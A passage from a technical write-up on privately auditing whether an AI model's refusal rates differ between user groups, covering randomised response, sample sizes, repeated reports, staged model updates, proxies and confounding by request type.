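where r_g is the shrinkage factor r from the yes/no case, calculated with ε_g. Randomising the outcome shrinks the gap again, by the corresponding factor r_v, so the developer sees only r_g·r_v·(p₁ − p₂).

With ε = 1 split evenly, both factors are 0.245. A gap between refusal rates of 5% and 6% shrinks from one percentage point to 0.06 points, and the binary formula gives about 10.4 million reports per group, compared with 153,000 when labels are visible. Halving the ε for the outcome multiplies the number of reports by 4, and flipping the labels multiplies it by a further 17.

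An even split makes the product r_g·r_v as large as possible. When ε is small, this product is about ε²/16, so the number of reports needed grows as 1/ε⁴, and halving ε multiplies that number by 16 instead of 4. Raising ε from 1 to 2 reduces the number needed to about 715,000 per group.

Separate randomisation keeps the permutation test valid, whatever the group sizes. If the groups have the same refusal rate, the reported outcome is independent of the reported label, so shuffling the labels does not change the distribution of the data.

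### Randomising the label and outcome together

*You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) presents two methods that treat the group label and outcome as a pair. Its setting is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without uploading their data. Each device, or client, tests the model on some of its own data and obtains a performance score between −1 and 1. The methods estimate the difference between two groups' mean scores. The score needs protection as well as the label because, if scores differ between groups, a client's score gives information about its label.

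In their first method, M_R, the phone takes five steps.

1. It keeps its group label with probability e^(ε_g)/(1 + e^(ε_g)) and otherwise switches to the other label.
2. If it switched, it replaces its score with 0.
3. It rounds its score v to +1 with probability (1 + v)/2 and to −1 otherwise. A score of 0 becomes a fair coin toss.
4. It reverses the sign with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε_v)).
5. It sends the label and the sign.

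Because of the second step, phones that switch labels add noise to the other group's total but don't shift it on average. Juarez and Korolova took this idea from *PCKV* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2019), which collects pairs such as a film and its rating. If a phone falsely reports that its user rated a film, it sends a random rating that averages zero. This rating contains no information about the user, so reporting the pair uses less of the privacy budget than reporting its two parts separately.

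The second method, M_L, also switches labels and sets the score to 0 for phones whose label switched. It then adds Laplace noise to the score instead of rounding it and randomising the sign. The noise scale is 2/ε_v for phones that kept their label, and the developer can choose a different scale for phones that switched.

### What privacy the two methods guarantee

According to Juarez and Korolova's theorem, M_R satisfies ε-LDP with ε equal to the larger of ε_g and ε_v. Each field could then use the whole privacy budget. But the proof contains an error. Consider a report with the first group's label and a plus sign. A phone in the first group with a score of 1 sends it with probability ab, where b = e^(ε_v)/(1 + e^(ε_v)). A phone in the second group sends it with probability (1 − a)/2, since it has to switch labels and then toss a coin. The ratio of these probabilities is

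e^(ε_g) · 2e^(ε_v)/(1 + e^(ε_v)).

The second factor lies between 1 and 2, but the proof treats it as at most 1. The correct guarantee is

ε = max{ε_v, ε_g + ln[2e^(ε_v)/(1 + e^(ε_v))]}.

With ε_g = ε_v = 1.86, this gives ε = 2.41, a weaker guarantee than the 1.86 claimed in the theorem but much stronger than the 3.72 from adding the two parameters.

For M_L, the proof is sound when all phones use the same noise scale. The guarantee is then the larger of ε_v and ε_g + ε_v/2, so the best choice is ε_v = ε and ε_g = ε/2. Juarez and Korolova also tune the scale for phones that switched labels, to reduce the error. Their proof doesn't cover this version, which satisfies no finite ε. If phones that switched use less noise, an extremely large reported value is far more likely to come from a phone that kept its label, and the ratio of the two probabilities grows without limit as the value increases.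 Their figures for the optimised M_L therefore come without a valid privacy guarantee.

For yes/no outcomes, M_R with the corrected formula and the best choice of parameters turns out to be a familiar method. It is generalised randomised response with k = 4 categories, one for each combination of group and outcome. With equal groups and ε = 1, the gap shrinks by a factor of

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 3) = 0.30,

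compared with 0.06 under separate randomisation. Telling 5% from 6% now takes about 400,000 reports per group instead of 10.4 million. Juarez and Korolova argue that protecting the two fields independently would destroy the information needed to measure the gap. In this example the information survives, but recovering it takes about 26 times as many reports.

The comparison slightly favours joint randomisation, because separate randomisation also guarantees ε = 0.5 for each field. Under joint randomisation, changing the label alone can still change the probability of a report by a factor of e. A developer who wants the stronger protection for the label needs to collect more reports.

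### The estimate depends on the group sizes

To estimate a group's mean score under M_R, the developer adds up the signs of all reports with that group's label and divides by a·r_v·n, where n is the true number of members among the reporting phones. Dividing by a corrects for members who switched to the other label, and dividing by r_v corrects for the reversed signs. The estimate is unbiased if the developer uses the correct n, but if n is wrong, the estimated mean is off by the same factor.

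Assuming the wrong group size n can bias the estimate of a group's mean. If the true mean is 0.8 and the developer assumes 50% too many members, the estimate averages 0.53. Juarez and Korolova suggest that n need not be accurate, because they find that an error of up to 50% makes little difference to their bound on the mean squared error when the groups are balanced. But that bound describes the case in which every score is zero, where a wrong n causes no bias.

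Small errors in the assumed group sizes matter when the outcome is rare. Suppose the assistant refuses 5.5% of users in both groups. Coding a refusal as +1 and any other outcome as −1 gives both groups a mean of −0.89. If the developer overstates the size of one group by 1% and understates the other by 1%, the estimated means differ by about 0.018. That looks like a 0.9 percentage point gap in refusal rates, almost as large as the gap the audit is meant to detect.

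Gu and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the denominator from the same randomised reports. Their estimate has some bias in small samples, which disappears as the number of users grows. In the refusal example, this raises the number of reports needed per group from about 400,000 to about 570,000.

A developer might skip the estimator and compare the reported refusal rates. With joint randomisation, that works only if the groups are equally large. A larger share of the smaller group's reports come from phones that switched labels and tossed a coin, so its reported refusal rate is closer to 50%. If the smaller group makes up 10% of users and the true rate is 5.5% in both groups, the reported rates at ε = 1 are 46% for the smaller group and 31% for the larger one. A permutation test on the reported labels would raise a false alarm almost every time.

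### How many clients the estimate needs

Juarez and Korolova calculated the smallest ε that keeps the error in the estimated gap below a given size with 99% probability. The next table gives their published values for M_R, which correspond to groups of equal size. The error is on the scale from −1 to 1, so for a yes/no outcome an error of 0.01 is half a percentage point.

| Clients in both groups | Error 0.1 | Error 0.01 | Error 0.001 |
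|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.86 | – | – |
| 1 million | 0.63 | – | – |
| 10 million | 0.23 | 1.86 | – |
| 100 million | 0.08 | 0.63 | – |
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.86 |

A dash means that no value of ε is enough, because rounding every score to +1 or −1 already adds too much variation. The published values of ε are too low. The corrected formula gives 2.41 instead of 1.86, 0.90 instead of 0.63, and 0.34 instead of 0.23. With a true ε of 1.86, the developer would need about 12 million clients instead of 10 million to achieve an error of 0.01.

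The table is too pessimistic in another respect. It relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, so it is loose for a sum of millions of small contributions. Under a normal approximation, the same accuracy needs about one fifteenth as many clients, or 800,000 instead of 12 million. Juarez and Korolova also found the bounds overly conservative when they tried them on performance data from a simulated federated system.

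They conclude that protecting privacy is "not necessarily in conflict" with identifying disparities, and note that in 2018 Siri had half a billion active clients and Google's Gboard keyboard had passed a billion installations. For two groups of similar size, the conclusion holds despite the error in the proof, because even with a true ε of 1.86, identifying a disparity requires only a small fraction of such a user base.

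The claim is weaker for unequal groups. In a poster on the same work, Juarez and Korolova say that the error stays small for group ratios of up to 1:10. Under their formula, the variance at 1:10 is about six times that for equal groups. By their method, an error of 0.01 at the published ε of 1.86 would then take about 63 million clients rather than 10 million. For a group of 1% of users, it would take about 3.6 billion. They acknowledge that the error grows rapidly for groups below 1%.

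The error grows so fast because most reports with the small group's label come from the large group. With joint randomisation at ε = 1 and a group that makes up 1% of users, fewer than 2 in 100 reports with that label come from real members. The number of reports wrongly given the label depends on the size of the whole user base, so the noise stays about the same as the group gets smaller, while the signal shrinks in proportion to the group's share. Halving the share therefore quadruples the number of users needed.

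### Why the smaller group sets the price

Unequal groups are also a problem when the labels are visible, though a less serious one. For a yes/no outcome, the variance of the difference between the groups' reported shares is

q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁ + q₂(1 − q₂)/n₂,

where n₂ is the number of reports from the larger group. As n₂ grows, the second term disappears and the first stays. Since the two numerators are nearly equal, even unlimited reports from the larger group can only about halve the variance. For refusal rates of 5% and 6% at ε = 1, this reduces n₁ from 153,000 to about 77,000 and no further.

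This matches the private rates from Mun and colleagues and from Kent and colleagues, which depend on n₁ alone. Kent and colleagues' bounds hold for any pair of sample sizes when the rules are fixed in advance. Earlier results on permutation tests either assumed groups of comparable size or depended much more heavily on α and β.

Without privacy, the larger sample can matter more. The smallest detectable L1 gap is then of order

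max{k^(1/2)/(n₁^(1/2) n₂^(1/4)), k^(1/4)/n₁^(1/2)}.

The first term contains n₂ because, with many categories, a test must first identify the common ones, and it can use the larger group's records to do so. Suppose there are 10,000 categories and the L1 gap is 0.5. Ignoring constants, equal groups need about 1,200 records each, but if the larger group has 10,000 records, the smaller group needs only 400. For groups of equal size, the first term is larger only when k exceeds 1/ρ⁴. With an L1 gap of 0.1, that means more than 10,000 categories, so few audits would benefit from extra records in the larger group.

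Local privacy removes this effect. Kent and colleagues show that comparing two unknown groups is as hard, up to constants and logarithmic factors, as comparing one group with a known distribution, so even knowing the larger group's output distribution exactly would not improve the rate.

The constants still improve, which can usefully increase power. In the example with rates of 5% and 6% and ε = 1, suppose the smaller group can supply only 100,000 reports.

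| Reports from the larger group | Power |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 62% |
| 200,000 | 74% |
| 1 million | 86% |
| Unlimited | 89% |

Kent and colleagues also found, in simulations with eight categories and ε = 2, that power kept rising as the larger group grew from 250 to 1,000 reports while the smaller group stayed at 250. The noise in the statistic U is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, so the extra 750 reports help about as much as increasing both groups from 250 to 400. They found similar improvements for continuous scores, with 500 reports in the smaller group and up to 1,500 in the larger. Extra reports from the larger group are therefore worth using if a developer already has them, but recruiting more members of the smaller group helps far more.

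### From group size to fleet size

The developer usually knows how many phones can report in total, so the next table converts n₁ into the size of the whole fleet. The refusal rate is 6% in the smaller group and 5% in the larger, with a total ε of 1, a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. Every phone sends one report. For joint randomisation, the developer estimates the group sizes from the reports.

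| Smaller group's share | Labels visible | Labels hidden, joint randomisation | Labels hidden, separate randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 305,000 | 1.1 million | 21 million |
| 10% | 850,000 | 12 million | 154 million |
| 1% | 7.7 million | 1.15 billion | 12.5 billion |
| 0.1% | 77 million | 114 billion | 1.2 trillion |

Making the smaller group's share ten times smaller multiplies the required fleet by about ten if labels are visible, and eventually by a hundred if they are hidden. With hidden labels, only the largest services could detect different treatment of a group that makes up 1% of users, and a group of 0.1% would require more phones than exist. Knowing the group sizes exactly would reduce the figures for joint randomisation by only about a third.

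Another advantage of visible labels is that the developer knows which users belong to the smaller group. It can ask all of them to report and only a sample of the larger group, so most users never have to take part.

A secure sum needs far fewer phones. If it counts the four combinations of group and outcome, the normal approximation gives about 4.6 million phones for a group that makes up 0.1% of users at ε = 1. A secure sum is the realistic option for small minorities whose labels must stay hidden, if users accept the trust it requires.

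### Giving the groups different levels of privacy

The two groups can use different values of ε. They may live in countries with different privacy laws, or one may be more exposed to harm if its data leaks. Using the smaller ε for both would be safe but would require more reports than necessary. Canonne and Sun proved that, under local privacy, each group needs a number of reports proportional to 1/ε², where ε is that group's own value, and that no method with rules fixed in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

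The result also lets a developer offer stronger privacy to a larger group. If one group is nine times the size of the other, it can use an ε one third as large, and its reports will contribute about as much noise as those of the smaller group. In the refusal example, a fleet of about 1.55 million phones would be enough with ε = 1 for the smaller group and ε = 1/3 for the larger one, compared with 850,000 if everyone used ε = 1.

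An audit can also give the smaller group weaker privacy protection. Raising that group's ε from 1 to 2 lowers the minimum number of reports it must supply from about 77,000 to 19,000, assuming the larger group supplies plenty. This may be the only way to audit a group with few members. But it reduces privacy for a minority, often the group with more to lose from exposure, to check whether the system treats that group fairly. Its members should have a say in that decision.

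The number of extra reports a group must supply for stronger privacy depends on whom users trust. In Canonne and Sun's results, halving one group's ε quadruples the number of reports it must supply under local privacy, at most quadruples it with shuffled reports, and at most doubles it under central privacy.

Different values of ε also require a different test, because a permutation test on the raw reports is valid only if every phone uses the same randomiser. For a single rate, the developer can correct each group's reported share for that group's noise and compare the results. For many categories, Canonne and Sun designed a statistic that makes a similar correction. They set its alarm threshold to keep both error rates below one third, which is far too lenient for an audit.

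Kent and colleagues compared this test with their own, giving both groups the same ε. The test's false-alarm rate was irregular with its original threshold, which they attribute to the choice of threshold and not to a weakness in the statistic. A permutation threshold fixed this, but the test still had less power than their own test in every setting they tried. For groups with different ε, a developer would probably have to set the threshold by simulation.

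Group-specific privacy is only practical when the group labels are visible. To correct for the randomiser, the developer has to know which one produced each report, and knowing that would reveal the user's group.

### Labels inferred from proxies

Many developers have no group labels. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) distinguishes several options. A developer can ask people directly, predict their characteristics from other data, or use a proxy such as a postcode without assigning a characteristic to anyone.

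A proxy for group membership weakens the signal much as a randomised label does. Suppose that 70% of users in one set of postcodes belong to a minority, compared with 10% elsewhere. If the refusal rate depends only on group membership, the gap between the two areas is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 times the gap between the groups. Detecting it takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many reports. For refusal rates of 5% and 6% at ε = 1, about 425,000 reports are needed from each set of postcodes, instead of 153,000 from each group.

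With a randomised label, the developer knows the error rate, and the errors are independent of the outcome. Neither is generally true of a proxy. Suppose a phone infers its user's language group from the keyboard setting, and only 60% of a minority use the minority-language keyboard. The assistant refuses 8% of these users and 3% of the other minority members, so the rate for the whole minority is 6%. If the majority's rate is 5%, the true gap is one percentage point, but the audit will find a gap of about three. If the minority members who use the majority keyboard were refused more often instead, the audit could miss the gap entirely. More reports would reduce the random error in these estimates but not the bias.

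Bogen advises treating inferred characteristics with great care and distinguishing them clearly from actual ones. A developer who uses postcodes should therefore report a difference between areas, unless it has separate evidence about the people who live there. A small survey asking users to report their own group could provide this evidence by showing how often postcodes predict group wrongly, and whether they do so more often for users whose requests the assistant refuses.

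Proxies don't remove the privacy problem either. A developer who predicts each user's religion creates a sensitive record even if the user never disclosed anything. Bogen recommends methods that avoid generating or storing such information in a form easily connected to individuals. One such method is to infer the label on the user's phone and randomise it before sending it. The losses from the proxy and the randomisation then multiply. With the postcode proxy and joint randomisation at ε = 1, the audit needs about 1.1 million reports from each set of postcodes, even if the two sets are equally large.

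## What if users report repeatedly while the system changes?

The sample sizes so far assume that each user sends one report, that the system stays the same while the reports come in, and that every phone adds noise in the same way. Real telemetry rarely meets these assumptions, because people use an assistant many times a day, developers replace models every few weeks, and old versions of the reporting software stay on phones for months. Some of these problems cause false alarms, while others only make the reports less informative than their number suggests.

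### Privacy per report and privacy per user

Suppose a phone reports every day with fresh noise each time. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017) point out in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* that T such reports protect the whole sequence only up to a factor of e^(Tε). At ε = 1, a month of daily reports has a total ε of 30, which gives almost no protection. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) give an example in *RAPPOR* of a phone that reports its true answer with probability 3/4. If that answer never changes and 75 of 100 reports are "yes", the probability that the true answer is "no" is about 10⁻²⁴.

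A privacy guarantee therefore has to specify what it covers. Kent, Berrett and Yu (2024), in *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy*, distinguish event-level privacy, which limits what the reports reveal about any one of a user's outcomes, from user-level privacy, which limits what they reveal about all of them together. A developer who advertises ε = 1 but collects a new report every day provides that guarantee only at the event level.

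Dividing a total of ε = 1 per user among several reports requires far more users than applying it all to one report. Telling a refusal rate of 5% from one of 6% takes 153,000 users per group if each reports on one randomly chosen request, but about 4.7 million if each sends 30 reports with ε = 1/30. Canonne and colleagues note that, for testing in general, sending m reports at ε/m is worse than picking one observation and ignoring the rest when the sample size grows as 1/ε².

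### Noise that the phone stores and reuses

Another way is to reuse the same noise. The phone randomises each possible outcome once, stores the results, and sends the stored result whenever that outcome occurs. If the outcome never changes, later reports reveal no more than the first.

RAPPOR adds a second layer, in which the phone applies fresh noise to the stored answer before each report. This makes it harder to track a phone by its answers. Each layer has its own ε. With the settings Erlingsson and colleagues used to collect the names of programs running on Windows computers, a single report had ε = 1.07, and any number of reports on the same program together had ε of at most 4.39. *Improving the utility of locally differentially private protocols* (2021) applies the same two layers to generalised randomised response.

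Stored noise protects less when outcomes change. If a user has w different values over time, the limit in Ding and colleagues' telemetry paper rises to e^(wε), and it applies only to comparisons with users whose values change on the same days. An observer who sees the stored answer change knows that the outcome changed. In their data on 3 million users' daily use of two apps, more than 2 million users of each app kept the same coarsely rounded value for all 31 days, so stored noise suited them. But between 1% and 5% of users had a pattern that at most one other user shared.

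An assistant's outcomes change from one request to the next, so most phones would soon use several stored answers. Unary encoding adds another risk because, with 100 categories, a stored row of zeros and ones is almost unique to its category. If the developer learns from another source which category produced a row, it can recognise that category whenever the phone sends the row again. Ding and colleagues avoid this by having each phone report on only a few randomly chosen positions, ideally one, so that many categories share the same answer.

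### What correlated reports are worth

Reports from the same user also carry less information than reports from different users. If a user sends m reports and any two of them have correlation c, the variance of the group's average is larger than for independent reports by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)c.

Suppose each phone handles 30 requests and refusals on the same phone have a correlation of 0.3, because some people ask for things that the assistant tends to refuse. The design effect is then 9.7, so 30 exact records from one user provide about as much information as three from different users.

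Fresh noise dilutes this correlation because it is independent from one report to the next. For a refusal rate p and an expected share q of "refused" reports, the correlation between two reports is

c · r²p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)],

where r is again the shrinkage factor for a yes/no report. At p = 5.5% and ε = 1, the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.016, and the design effect of 30 reports is only about 1.5.

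Stored noise has the opposite effect, because most of a phone's 30 reports repeat the same stored answer for "not refused", including any error in it. The correlation between two reports rises to about 0.89, well above that of the outcomes themselves, and the design effect is 27. Thirty reports from one phone then carry about as much information as 1.1 independent reports, and 30 million reports from a million phones carry about as much as 1.1 million.

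If the developer ignores this, the false-alarm rate rises, because a permutation test that shuffles individual reports treats them as independent and sets its threshold too low. In this example, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 11% of the time with fresh noise and about 71% of the time with stored noise.

The developer can fix this by shuffling users, keeping all the reports from each phone together. As Kent and colleagues explain, a permutation test controls false alarms if reshuffling doesn't change the distribution of the data under the null hypothesis. Shuffling independent users meets this condition even if each user's reports are strongly correlated, provided the number of reports per user has the same distribution in both groups. If one group uses the assistant more, the developer can take the same number of reports from every phone.

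Real collections often contain multiple reports from the same source. Erlingsson and colleagues received 186,792 reports from 10,133 Windows computers, about 18 from each. If any two reports from the same computer had a correlation of 0.1, the whole collection would provide about as much information as 68,000 independent reports.

Clusters can also be larger than a single user. People in one region may depend on the same servers, so an outage affects them all. If the outcomes of users in the same region have a correlation of 0.01, fresh noise reduces it to about 0.0005 at ε = 1, but with 10,000 users per region the design effect is still 6.3. If each region belongs to only one of the groups, a test that shuffles users then raises a false alarm about 44% of the time. Shuffling whole regions solves this if there are enough of them. With three regions in each group, there are only 20 ways to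 assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1 and the test can never raise an alarm at the 5% level.

### Summarising before randomising

A phone that holds many outcomes can summarise them all, randomise the summary, and send it once with the full ε. This can work better than reporting just one outcome.

Canonne and colleagues use this idea to compare an unknown distribution over k categories with a known one. They assign each user one of k sets, each containing half of the categories. The user's phone counts how many of its m outcomes fall into that set and sends one randomised bit indicating whether at least half do. If each outcome has a 51% chance of falling into the set, the chance that at least half of 25 outcomes do is about 54%. The deviation from 50% grows from one percentage point to about four, without using more of the privacy budget. A few users run a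 separate check for sets with very uneven probabilities, where this amplification levels off.

The number of users required is of order k^(3/2)/(mε²ρ²), up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is the L1 gap. For this task, one phone with m outcomes is therefore roughly as useful as m phones with one outcome each. The result applies until a phone has enough outcomes to run the test by itself. It doesn't cover comparing two unknown groups.

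Kent, Berrett and Yu found the same equivalence for estimating a mean. In their method, half of the users first send noisy votes for the interval that contains their average. The other half then clip their averages to a narrow range around the winning interval, so they need to add much less noise. Collecting more outcomes per user eventually stops helping, because users would have to randomise even the exact mean. But this happens only when the number of outcomes per user is exponential in nε², where n is the number of users, so the limit hardly matters for an audit with thousands of users.

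For refusals, a natural summary is whether the assistant refused the user at least once in 30 requests. The table compares this summary with the other options for refusal rates of 5% and 6%. It assumes a within-user correlation of 0.3 in both groups and, for the last row, that users' refusal rates follow a beta distribution.

| What each phone sends | Total ε per user | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
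| 30 reports with ε = 1/30 each | 1 | 4.7 million |
| One report on a random request | 1 | 153,000 |
| 30 reports with stored noise, ε = 1 | up to 2, and changes are visible | 137,000 |
| 30 reports with fresh noise, ε = 1 each | 30 | 7,500 |
| One report on "refused at least once" | 1 | 8,100 |

The summary needs about one nineteenth as many users as a report on a single request, with the same privacy. About 28% of users in one group and 33% in the other have had at least one refusal, so the gap is nearly five percentage points instead of one. The outcome is also no longer rare, which avoids much of the increase in users that local privacy requires for rare outcomes.

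The drawback is that the summary tests a different hypothesis. Suppose the assistant refuses 5% of requests in both groups. In the first group, refusals fall on users at random, so 79% of users have at least one refusal in 30 requests. In the second, refusals have the correlation of 0.3, and only 28% of users have at least one. The test would raise an alarm although the refusal rates are equal. Some developers may still want to know that refusals fall on fewer users in the second group. Every phone also has to summarize the same number of requests for the summaries to be comparable.

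### Many measures and many groups

A developer may want to compare J measures, such as refusals, latency and reply length. As with several scores per output, assigning each user to one measure multiplies the number of users needed by J. If every user instead reports on all J measures and splits a small ε among them, the number needed grows by a factor of about J², because the noise variance of an estimate from n users is proportional to 1/(nε²).

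*AHEAD* (2021), a study of queries about ranges of values, compares the exact noise variances and shows that splitting the users is better than splitting ε, for every value of ε. For ten measures and ε = 1, its formulas give a variance about 11 times smaller. Detecting a difference between 5% and 6% on each of ten measures takes about 1.5 million users per group if the developer splits the users, and about 15.7 million if it splits ε.

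Under central privacy, by contrast, splitting ε across the measurements is better than dividing the users among them. *Answering Multi-Dimensional Range Queries under Local Differential Privacy* (2020) explains that a trusted party adds the same amount of noise to a count however many users are in it. If the party counts only one tenth of the users, it has to multiply the noisy count by ten, which multiplies the noise variance by 100. Splitting ε ten ways also multiplies the noise variance by 100 but avoids the sampling error.

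Adding groups doesn't use more of the privacy budget if the group labels are visible. Ten language groups make 45 pairs, but a single report from each user can be used in all nine comparisons that involve their group. Measures that describe the same outcome, such as failure and refusal, can also share one report with several categories.

Every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when there are no gaps. *SUP* (2025), which studies private multiple testing, names the two error rates that developers usually control. The family-wise error rate is the probability of any false alarm, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

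The Bonferroni correction, which Mun and colleagues use in their adaptive test, keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below α by running each of J tests at level α/J. For ten tests, this raises the number of reports per test by about 70%, so the ten measures now take about 2.6 million users per group. For all 45 pairs of language groups, the correction roughly doubles the number of reports each group needs. The permutation test also needs more shuffles, because with 999 the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, only just below the 0.0011 level for each of the 45 tests.

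Two other procedures are less strict. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/J, the next with α/(J − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never raises fewer alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/J, and raises an alarm for that test and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.019, with the rest above 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm raise two alarms at the 5% level, and Benjamini-Hochberg raises four. The usual guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg requires independent p-values or certain kinds of positive dependence. The p-values are independent if the users are split among the measures, but not if comparisons share a group.

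These corrections need no extra noise under local privacy, but they need valid p-values. In a simulation with a million reports, Erlingsson and colleagues found 47 strings that passed a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, and two of them didn't occur in the population. A valid correction should produce any such errors in at most one run in twenty. One run is weak evidence, but their method selects candidate strings and then tests them on the same data, which tends to make p-values too small. A developer who searches the reports for the most suspicious measure and then tests it on the same reports has the same problem.

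### Users who differ within a group

People in the same group use an assistant for different things, so each has a different distribution of outcomes. These differences don't matter if the developer draws users at random from a large population and each sends one report, but they could if the users are a fixed set, such as all the customers of one company, and the question is about their average.

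Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples*, studied this problem without privacy. They showed that with one record from each of at most k/2 users, no test can reliably tell whether the average distribution over k categories is uniform. Their proof compares two populations of k/2 users. In the first, each user always receives one category that no other user receives, so the average distribution covers only half of the categories. In the second, each user receives one of two categories at random, and no two users share a category, so the average distribution covers all k categories equally. In both cases, the records contain k/2 different categories, once each.

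A second record from each user removes the difficulty, because it shows whether users tend to repeat themselves. With two records per user, the test by Garg and colleagues needs on the order of √k/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ users to compare an average with a known distribution. For 100 categories and a gap of 0.1, the second term is ten times the first. De Palma, Fanizza and colleagues (2025), in *Non-iid hypothesis testing*, removed the second term, leaving the same rate as for identical users. To compare two groups, Garg and colleagues use three records per user, though they believe two would be enough. The records must stay grouped by user, since Garg and colleagues proved that tests that pool all the records can fail even with a number of users proportional to k.

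These results have little effect on locally private audits, which already need far more than k/2 users. For 100 categories, the impossibility result rules out a test with 50 users, while unary encoding at ε = 1 needs 3.1 million per group to detect an evenly spread L1 gap of 0.1. The statistic U compares reports from different users. If those users are a fixed set who differ from one another, its expected value falls by at most 2s²/(n₁ − 1), where s is the shrinkage factor for unary encoding. In this example, that is less than 1% of the signal. These differences also make the group averages slightly more stable than the permutation test assumes, which tends to reduce false alarms in large samples.

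The problem is more serious when users trust an intermediary and the number of categories is huge. With a million products and an L1 gap of 0.1, the non-private rate gives about 215,000 records per group, ignoring constants. If each record came from a different member of a fixed set of users who differ from one another, no test with fewer than 500,000 records could be reliable in the worst case.

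### When the groups receive an update on different dates

Developers often release a new model in stages, by country or language, and this can trigger a false alarm even when each version treats the groups alike. Suppose the old version refuses 8% of requests in both groups and the new one refuses 4%. The developer collects reports for 30 days, and the first group receives the new version after 10 days and the second after 20. Over the whole period, the refusal rate is 5.3% in the first group and 6.7% in the second. With 153,000 reports per group at ε = 1, a test on the pooled reports raises an alarm about 96% of the time.

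To avoid this, each phone can send the model's version number with its report. The developer compares the groups within each version and averages the differences, weighting each version by n₁ₕn₂ₕ/(n₁ₕ + n₂ₕ), where n₁ₕ and n₂ₕ are the numbers of reports from the two groups on version h. The permutation test shuffles labels only among reports on the same version. In this example, the developer needs about 12.5% more reports than without a staged release, because each version has twice as many reports from one group as from the other. The increase is larger when the groups spend less time on the same version. If the first group had received the update after 3 days and the second after 27, the developer would need 2.8 times as many reports as without a staged release.

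If users report more than once, shuffling within versions isn't enough. The same phone then sends reports from both versions, and update dates differ between the two groups, so whole users are no longer interchangeable. The developer can instead use only the first 10 days, when everyone has the old version, and the last 10, when everyone has the new one. Users in both groups then have the same schedule, so the developer can shuffle them. This discards a third of the reports but also removes differences due to the date, such as a news event that changes what people ask.

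Averaging over versions can hide a gap that changes direction. If the old version refuses the second group one percentage point more often and the new version refuses the first group one percentage point more often, the two differences cancel. Testing each version separately at a 2.5% significance level would detect this, but would require about 417,000 reports per group over the 30 days.

None of this shows how the next version will behave. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, address that problem for an auditor who has a random sample of inputs with the model's decisions. The owner tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to. The auditor estimates the current gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions and looks for models in that class with the same gap. The weaker form of the audit requires finding one such model, while the stronger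 form requires identifying all of them. Ajarra and Basu prove that both are possible for any finite class and introduce a complexity measure, the SP dimension, that governs how many samples the weaker form needs for infinite classes.

Yan and Zhang's earlier approach required an updated model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of test inputs. Ajarra and Basu argue that this effectively rules out any meaningful update. Their method allows more change, but a developer with only randomised reports couldn't use it, because the reports don't link inputs to decisions. The developer would need a separate test set, or enough new reports for each release. If it releases a new version every two weeks, it has only two weeks to collect all the reports it needs to assess each one.

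### Phones that add different amounts of noise

Updates to the reporting software can cause false alarms too. Suppose the assistant refuses 5.5% of users in both groups and most phones use ε = 1. If 10% of the phones in one group still run an old version with ε = 2, that group's share of "refused" reports falls by 1.3 points. A developer who assumes ε = 1 everywhere would mistake this for a 2.9-point gap in refusal rates. If only 1% run the old version, the apparent gap is still 0.3 points. Collecting more reports makes the false alarm more likely.

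If each report includes the software version that produced it, the developer can equalise the noise afterwards. In their telemetry paper, Ding and colleagues proved that flipping a randomised bit again with probability γ has the same effect as using a smaller ε from the start. The second flip multiplies the shrinkage factor r by 1 − 2γ. To turn reports with ε = 2 into reports with ε = 1, the developer flips each one with probability 19.7%. All the reports then have the same noise, and the permutation test is valid again. The same method works for each entry of a row in unary encoding, with a different γ.

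Equalising the noise discards information. If everyone in one group uses ε = 1 and everyone in the other uses ε = 2, telling 5% from 6% takes 153,000 reports per group after the extra flips. Correcting each group's share for its own noise takes only about 95,000, but the developer must then use a large-sample threshold instead of a permutation test.

Both repairs assume that the software adds the intended noise. A faulty random number generator on one type of phone would have the same effect as a different ε, and the developer couldn't detect it from the version number. The developer can check by having some phones randomise a fixed answer, such as "not refused", and send the result marked as a test. These reports contain nothing about the user, so they don't reduce privacy. At ε = 1, about 26.9% of them should be "refused", and a different share in one group would show that its phones add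 the wrong amount of noise.

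## Does a detected gap show unequal treatment, and does silence clear the system?

If the phones add the right noise and both groups use the same model version, an alarm is good evidence that the groups received different outputs. But the groups may also have made different requests. Suppose an assistant receives ordinary requests and sensitive ones, such as questions about medicines. The table shows two possible systems. Each cell gives a request type's share of a group's requests and its refusal rate.

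| System | Group | Ordinary | Sensitive | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | First | 85%, refuses 2% | 15%, refuses 22% | 5% |
| Even-handed | Second | 80%, refuses 2% | 20%, refuses 22% | 6% |
| Biased | First | 80%, refuses 2% | 20%, refuses 22% | 6% |
| Biased | Second | 90%, refuses 3% | 10%, refuses 33% | 6% |

The even-handed system refuses each type of request equally often for both groups, but with 153,000 reports per group at ε = 1, a test of the overall refusal rates would raise an alarm 80% of the time. The biased system refuses the second group one and a half times as often for both types of request. That group asks fewer sensitive questions, so the overall rates match, and no number of reports on refusals alone would reveal the bias.

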